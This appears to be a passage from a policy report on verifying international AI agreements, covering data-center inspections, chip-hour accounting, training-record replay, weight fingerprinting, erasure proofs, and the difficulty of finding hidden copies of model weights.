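Parshall also assumes that inspectors can trust the data from the grid, that the sites draw their power from it, and that a visit always exposes the chips. The first assumption is reasonable if a government is looking for a private company that has broken the law, but much less so if the government itself is cheating, because it can tell the utility what to report. Parshall's method can therefore help an honest government complete its own register, but foreign inspectors would need their own meters on the grid or some other way to check the utility's readings. South Africa supplied the Y-Plant's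 electricity figures too, but the IAEA could compare them with many other records.

### Inside a declared data center

Inspectors checking a declared data center with, say, 30,000 chips would begin with the building. Before the visit, they could compare the declared floor plan with permits and old satellite images. Images taken before the roof went on are particularly useful because they may show how many rows of equipment the hall was designed to hold. On site, the inspectors would measure the rooms and follow the power cables and cooling pipes to check that none led to a room missing from the plan. The inspectors at Vastrap stood in a shed over a test shaft and reported nothing amiss, so the team should include people who have built data centers and may notice what others would miss.

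Next the team would count the servers and look for a random sample of the registered chips. It should also pick chips in the hall and look up their serial numbers in the register. This second check can reveal chips that the state never listed, but only in rooms the inspectors can enter.

Electricity records provide another check, but the building's main meter is a poor basis for it because the reading includes cooling. According to Parshall's figures, an H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds between 30 and 110 percent. The declared 30,000 chips and their cooling could therefore draw between 39 and 63 MW. A reading of 56 MW might mean 30,000 chips with inefficient cooling or 40,000 with efficient cooling. Inspectors could greatly reduce this uncertainty by measuring the power to the servers separately.

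In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of operations, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. They think this rough measurement might reveal only large violations. The pattern of energy use over time can reveal more. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues showing that a site's power use varies differently when it trains a model than when it runs one.

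Inspectors would also compare the cabling with the declared connections and the network logs with the declared jobs. Large bursts of data leaving the building at regular intervals might come from a training run split across several sites, although ordinary backups could look similar.

These findings describe the data center on one day. To keep them current, the team would leave cameras, power sensors and seals behind, or stay on site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recalls that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A similar post at a data center could stop chips from leaving unnoticed. Under the MIRI draft, the operator has to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't establish,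 and inspectors then need only confirm that those chips stay off.

### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they compute, and no company or army would let foreign inspectors read its code or copy its model weights. Harack and colleagues think outside observation can show only the broad outline of a state's computing, so the state has to help prove what its chips are doing. Their scheme needs purpose-built verification hardware installed in the data centers. It also needs a separate data center that both sides have examined and trust, where they can run checks on secret information without revealing it to each other.

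Baker and colleagues describe checks that could use this kind of equipment. Devices on the network would record data passing between the chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. The operator would declare which jobs it had run. Trusted chips would repeat selected parts of a job and compare the results with the record. They would also add up all the declared work and compare it with the total implied by the power readings, so that an operator could not leave a job out. The inspectors would learn whether the work matched the declaration, but would not receive the code or the weights.

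Engineers could add some of these devices to existing chips, which is important because every chip in a first declaration would already exist. But much of the equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including building network devices and tamper-proof enclosures that both sides trust, proving from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared job, and detecting code written to fool the repeat test. Even when the equipment is ready, it will monitor only the data centers that have it.

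A check can also reveal more than its designers intended. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that a rival could use even summary reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially by combining them with satellite images, hiring data and supply records. The rival could also store the reports and analyze them again years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants the inspected state to be able to verify what inspectors collected and kept. He doubts that anyone can prevent leaks completely and expects states to respond by restricting access, which would leave inspectors less certain and make them ask for more access.

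### Who decides where inspectors go

| Kind of inspection | Who chooses the place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The agreement, usually from the declared sites | May never reach an undeclared building |
| Invited | The inspected state offers or agrees to a visit | The state can refuse or limit access |
| Challenge | Another member, or the inspectorate if the agreement allows it | Governments are reluctant to make the accusation |

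Routine inspections can cover many sites. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Routine inspections are the natural way to check declared data centers, but inspectors would not schedule a visit to a hidden one.

Inspectors investigated South Africa's former weapons program mainly through visits made at the government's invitation. This arrangement would be much weaker in a state that had something to hide, because inspectors with no right to enter a building could learn little from being refused.

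States that accept challenge inspections agree in advance to admit inspectors if another member suspects a violation at a particular place. But governments hesitate to accuse each other, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that formal challenges go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. The IAEA's special inspections are similar, and North Korea refused a request for one in 1993.

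### Inspections triggered by data

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a way around this reluctance in an article for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They had studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that states in two-party treaties almost always inspected each other, while treaties with many members used international inspectors about half the time. For AI, they recommend a new international inspectorate with three parts.

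A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as information that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others in response to a request or an anomaly. A sufficiently strange pattern would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The article doesn't define an anomaly or explain how the inspectorate would set the trigger.

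States could object that an automatic trigger for inspections takes a sensitive political decision away from them. Daley gives a precedent from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. They had other differences too, but the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Governments that argued over four visits a year might not accept an unlimited number chosen by a computer. A yearly limit would make the trigger easier to accept, and the inspectorate could use its visits to check the strongest anomalies. A state could still refuse entry, but it would be refusing a procedure it had already accepted rather than an accusation from a rival.

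Companies would worry more about the monitoring network than about occasional visits, because detailed power and cloud data could reveal their research schedules and customers. Ordinary electricity customers may also object. When Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who used unusually large amounts of power, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. The network could send the inspectorate only alarms and leave the detailed readings with the utility or cloud company. That would protect more secrets, but inspectors would have to trust the equipment that triggers the alarms.

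False alarms are the most practical objection, and their number is very uncertain in Parshall's data. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. A trigger based on extremely steady load would flag about 7,000 of them if ordinary buildings had such loads as often as those in his measured sample. That is more than twice the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out worldwide in a year. But a simulation meant to represent the whole American building stock contains almost no such buildings, and at that rate the trigger would flag about 15. Somebody would have to test a trigger on real grid data before a treaty could depend on it. Asking the owner for an explanation before sending a team would eliminate many false alarms, though it would give a dishonest owner some warning.

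The proposal is most convincing for declared data centers, where the inspectorate could install its own sensors and learn what normal use looks like. For undeclared ones, it depends mainly on grid data, which a cheating government could falsify. A treaty could partly address this by forbidding members to interfere with each other's satellites or to hide sites from them. The Alva Myrdal Centre's database contains 10 clauses against interference and 7 against concealment, all in bilateral treaties.

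Automatic triggers could also save time. Daley notes that if inspectors discover a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". Parshall's random inspections allow two years to find a site, long enough for the operator to finish the model and send it elsewhere.

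## Accounting for model weights that already exist

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but the result is one file. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a post about erasing AI servers, reports that filling a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. A data-center link running at 400 gigabits per second could carry the same amount in 20 seconds.

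Model weights also differ from uranium because they can be copied. Any HEU in a hidden bomb had to be missing from somewhere else, so a good enough material balance could in principle reveal it. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so a state can declare a model, let inspectors examine it and keep a second copy without creating a discrepancy in any account. Inspectors have no conserved quantity from which to calculate how many copies should exist.

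A state that says it has declared all its weights is really making three claims, and evidence for one of them does little to support the others:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| This model is the one we declared | Fingerprints, supervised storage, a training record that inspectors can replay | Every other model |
| We trained no other model | A balance of all the work the chips could have done | Models that the state copied, stole or trained abroad |
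| No other copy survives | Erasure tests, access logs, interviews, whistleblowers | A drive that nobody mentions |

### Checking a declared model

#### Fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A state can therefore give inspectors the fingerprint and keep the weights secret, but it cannot later pass off another model as the original. It can also fingerprint the file in blocks and combine the results into one number. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the owner can later reveal chosen blocks and prove that they match the combined number, without revealing the rest.

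*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, suggests a rule that would amount to a declaration of models. Developers would give at least one independent body fingerprints of all their checkpoints (the copies saved during training) and of the training data used between checkpoints.

Fingerprints are poor at finding hidden copies because changing one parameter in a trillion by a tiny amount produces a completely different fingerprint, even though the model behaves as before. Inspectors can use a match to confirm that two files are identical, but they learn almost nothing from a mismatch about whether one file is a disguised copy of the other. They could compare a suspicious file's parameters directly with those of the declared model, but they would have to find the file first.

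#### Supervised storage

Inspectors could also monitor the declared copy. The state would keep the weights in a sealed room with cameras. They would be encrypted, and the state and the inspectors would each hold part of the key, so that neither could decrypt them alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar "two-person rule" for starting training runs.

Stored weights are harder to supervise if people are still using the model, because its answers have to leave the building. An operator could smuggle the weights out a little at a time, disguised as ordinary traffic. One defense is to recompute the answers on separate machines and check that nothing has been added. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes this to stop developers from smuggling out training data, and puts the remaining hidden capacity below 0.01 percent.

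How quickly a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out depends as much on the speed of the connection as on the share of traffic that could carry hidden data. If that share were 0.01 percent, sending out the whole model would take a little over two days on a fully used 400-gigabit-per-second link and two and a half years on a 1-gigabit-per-second link. At either speed, supervision protects only the copy that the state brought to the room, and only from the day it arrived.

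#### Training records

A fingerprint identifies a file of weights but doesn't show how they were trained. A state could present an old, weak model as its best, or understate the computing used to train a strong one. To check the state's account, inspectors need the training record, which includes the code, the data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. They can load one checkpoint, repeat the training that followed, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint.

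Researchers proposed this kind of check in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. Yonadav Shavit designed a treaty system around it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained the snapshots. The snapshots were a useful addition because they would give inspectors evidence not selected by the developer. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up an untracked stock.

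By 2026 researchers had made such checks much cheaper. In September, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, described software that records every update during training. It reduces the weights to a much smaller set of numbers, hashes those, and adds the result to a signed chain in which each entry has to start where the last one ended. It also replays a random sample of updates. Replaying 1 percent of them on a model with 2 billion parameters made training take at most 1.19 times as long. If a developer falsified 300 updates, then:

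chance that no replay hits a false update = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

Liu and Sharma want to make published research more trustworthy. The practical version of their method assumes that the developer can't forge or alter a disguised checking program that runs on the developer's own machine. That assumption is fair for a graduate student who wants a place on a leaderboard, but poor for a government with an intelligence service. Their largest model was also about 500 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

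*SciCheck* (2026) has another party repeat the work instead. The developer publishes a fingerprint of each batch of checkpoints before learning which parts of the run the verifier will choose, so it can't prepare only those parts. The developer may then delete the checkpoints the verifier did not choose. This saves a lot of storage, but it would be a mistake under a treaty, because inspectors who became suspicious later could not examine the deleted checkpoints.

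Replays by honest developers don't always match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently and the differences accumulate. *OVIG* (2026) therefore tolerates as much drift as a change of hardware normally causes. This tolerance also gives developers some room to cheat.

#### Proofs that reveal nothing else

This replaying requires someone to see the data and the code, unless the work happens in a place that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that by letting a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A proof takes seconds at most to check but is extremely slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of light fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a 100-day training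 run would take about 270 years on the same hardware.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that developers could instead commit to the whole run and prove only randomly chosen parts of it. In June 2026 they estimated that a working demonstration was about 36 months away and would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Their design covers only the main training run of models that use all their parameters for every word. It does not yet cover the reinforcement learning that follows, or models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. These are large gaps, because many of the strongest models have that structure.

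Their design also needs an independent device to record network traffic during training. Without it, they warn, a developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place.

This is a serious problem for a first declaration, because nobody attached such a device to the runs that produced today's models. A state can fingerprint its old records now, but that proves only that they exist now. The IAEA could have the ink in the Y-Plant's records dated, but anyone can change the date on a computer file.

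Re-running old training from its records would still be worthwhile. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partial re-running in a mutually trusted data center should be able to verify practically every property of a run if the developer kept enough checkpoints. A forger would have to invent a long series of training steps that actually produce the declared weights. That sounds difficult, but Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such tests among the unsolved problems. Even a perfect record would not show whether the state has other models that it did not declare.

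### What else the chips could have trained

Inspectors can look for undeclared models by working out how much of the chips' computing the owner can't account for, as the Y-Plant capacity study did for enrichment.

The figures in this example are invented. A company had 50,000 chips for a full year of 8,760 hours:

50,000 × 8,760 = 438 million chip-hours

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Training declared models | 180.0 |
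| Running models for customers | 150.0 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 40.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 24.2 |
| Unexplained | 43.8 |

A tenth of the total is unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the missing hours could have supplied:

43.8 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The unexplained hours could have been used to train a model of that size, with computing left over. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the same hours could instead have produced about 20 models like it.

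| Hidden run to rule out | Largest share of the year's chip-hours that can stay unexplained |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 6 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 0.5 percent |
| The MIRI draft's legal limit (10²⁴ FLOP) | 0.16 percent |

A well-run company with good logs might manage 6 percent. Half a percent seems out of reach for a year that has already passed.

These limits also depend on the owner explaining its hours truthfully. An owner could claim that its declared training ran less efficiently than it did, and use the leftover hours for something else. Inspectors could test this by repeating part of a job and timing it, but Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best efficiency a job could have reached is another open problem. Hours would be even easier to hide under "experiments and failed runs", because a failed run leaves no model to show inspectors.

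A state could also disguise training as work for customers, since inspectors can't read private conversations to confirm that they took place. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inspectors could tell the two apart without seeing confidential information, because running models naturally has a property called compartmentalization that frontier training can't have. Testing for this property might prevent future cheating in a monitored data center, but it can't be applied to past work.

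Even a perfect balance would only limit what someone could have trained on the chips it covers. A state could account for every hour of every chip it owns and still have an undeclared frontier model, because it could have stolen a foreign model, received one from an ally, or brought home weights that a company trained on rented chips in another country.

International records could help a little, because every fine-tuned model descends from an original training run. If all countries declared their large runs, inspectors would have a list of the models that might have been copied, though they still would not know who had the copies.

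### What an erasure test proves

If the state agrees to delete a model, an inspector can use a proof of secure erasure to check that a device has overwritten its memory. In the earliest version, from 2010, the inspector sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, then asks for a result that the device can calculate only if it has stored all the data. Random data can't be compressed, so if the result is correct, the memory had no room for anything else.

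AI servers can hold so much data that sending enough to fill a whole rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. samdorey therefore has each machine generate the data itself from a short starting value. This creates a loophole, because a machine could delete the data and regenerate whichever piece the inspector asked for.

The method closes the loophole by making every piece depend on many earlier ones and requiring an answer within a millisecond. In samdorey's tests, a server processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but regenerating a missing piece would take at least 65,536.

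These tests used a server with Nvidia H200 chips. By scaling up the results, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. The team also ran the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, with 2 gigabytes of memory and an attached drive. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven methods on three microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were workable, though none was best in every setting.

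Erasing a data center raises problems that erasing one device doesn't. The operator has to wipe every machine at once, or the weights could move from a machine waiting its turn to one that has already passed. Each machine also has to reserve a little memory for the software that runs the test. samdorey thinks this can be less than 1 gibibyte, about a thousandth of a one-terabyte model. At 1 gibibyte each, though, about 930 machines could together hide the whole model in that space.

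Older methods also assumed that the device had no outside help during the test. Gil-Pons and colleagues note that the first methods that provably limit cheating under weaker assumptions appeared only in 2024. They also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which has to withstand forensic recovery, so a state that wanted to reassure its rivals would do better to shred the drives.

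Even then, the inspectors would know only that those drives no longer held the model. The test would give the same result if the operator had another copy elsewhere, which it could load the next morning. Erasure tests are more useful where inspectors control what enters and leaves. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes to destroy new checkpoints before anyone can move them. That would hinder new training but would not address copies that already exist.

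Deletion can also destroy evidence. If the state erases the only declared copy, inspectors have nothing to compare with a suspicious file that turns up five years later. Keeping one encrypted copy under joint control would avoid this, much as the IAEA kept Libya's bomb drawings in secure stores abroad, but someone might steal the copy.

### Open models, distillation and know-how

Counting copies is pointless for models whose weights have been published. In July 2025, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, and anyone can download them. A state could declare such a model, but nobody could confirm that the state had deleted every copy, and it could download another.

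Hidden weights would matter more under an agreement that stopped frontier training. While developers keep training, public models soon catch up with a secret one, so hiding it doesn't matter much. Without that training, a state with a secret model only slightly better than the public ones could keep its lead for years.

The MIRI draft tries to stop people from greatly improving open models by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP. But the draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and Scher and colleagues' figures imply that 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. By the same figures, they would take two years to reach the limit on new models.

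A state could also use distillation to keep the capabilities of a model it says it has deleted. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model has different weights, often far fewer of them, so neither a fingerprint nor a direct comparison of weights would link it to the first.

A rough calculation shows how little computing this can take. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. If a state used 100 billion tokens of answers to train a model with 30 billion parameters, it would need:

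6 × 30 billion × 100 billion = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

That is far too little to detect in a balance of 438 million chip-hours, and 16 H100s could do it in about two weeks. The smaller model would probably be worse than the original, especially on unfamiliar problems. But the state could also save the answers and train on them later. At four bytes per token, they would take up 400 gigabytes and look like any other collection of text.

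Deleting files does not remove what engineers have learned. They would remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, so a second attempt would cost less than the first. South Africa's enrichment specialists also kept their skills, and according to Kelley, some later worked for the Khan network. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some research as well as model training. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research, few enough for governments to track and interview. These measures could badly restrict the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong.

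### Logs and people

If no measurement can find a hidden copy, inspectors have to work out who could have made one. Access logs record which accounts opened the weights, when, and from which machines. Backup systems, cloud bills and records of shipments between sites may reveal copies missing from the official list. Inspectors could compare these sources much as the IAEA compared the accounting records of different plants.

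Logs are more useful for finding mistakes than deliberate concealment. A company that forgot a backup from 2025 would probably find it in its logs. An administrator who meant to keep a copy could turn off logging or remove a drive, and a one-terabyte transfer would hardly stand out at a company that moves many times that amount every day.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Inspectors could question engineers separately about the same training run, asking what they called it, how many checkpoints they kept, which team received the result and why the project ended. The answers should agree with each other and with the records. Staff may know things their government does not, as the workers at Somchem did. But South African officials gave inspectors almost identical prepared answers about the 1979 flash, and a state with a secret AI project could coach its staff too.

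Baker and colleagues favor interviews and whistleblower programs partly because these are relatively simple and could start without new technology, but they are unsure how well either would work. They say better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends greatly on how many people know about it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of them has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others.

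100 people: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent chance of at least one report

5 people: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent

A secret training run needs engineers, technicians, managers and people to pay the bills, so it could plausibly involve a hundred people. Keeping a copy of the weights on a drive in a safe might take five, and the state could choose them for their loyalty. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore fairly good evidence against undeclared training but poor evidence against undeclared copies.

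Whistleblower protection also has to work when the government itself is cheating, because ordinary employment law won't help someone whose own state wants to silence them. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from such suppression, and the MIRI draft requires protected channels for reports. To be credible, a program would probably also have to offer money and a safe place to live abroad, and release staff from their secrecy agreements when they talk to inspectors. It should limit what they may disclose, or companies will fear that employees will use the protection to hand over trade secrets.

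Intelligence agencies can look for copies without the state's permission. But their findings are harder for other members to check, and an accusation based on a secret source may persuade only the accuser's allies.

### Whether controlling chips is enough

The best argument for tolerating this uncertainty is that weights are useless without chips. Even a hidden model has to be loaded onto a computer before anyone can use it, and serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once takes a large data center. If inspectors know where the chips are and what they are used for, hidden weights may not matter much.

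Scher and colleagues broadly agree. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is misusing an old one.

But a state can run a large model on few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. A group of 16, which the draft lets a state leave unregistered, would have some memory left over for running it. The group could serve only a small number of users, but that might be enough for a team designing a cyberattack or looking for better training methods. The state could also use the chips to keep improving the model between jobs.

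Scher and colleagues were also judging the models of August 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Once models can cause catastrophic harm or substantially automate AI research, hiding a copy would be a serious violation in itself, and inspectors would have no better way to find it.

Chip control therefore works well against hidden weights when the danger comes from using a model on a large scale, but poorly when a few copies would be enough. Governments could respond by lowering the threshold for registration, which Scher and colleagues suggest might have to fall to eight H100s. A model with a trillion parameters would not fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s at one byte per parameter, but it would fit at half a byte, which engineers can often use with only a modest loss of quality.
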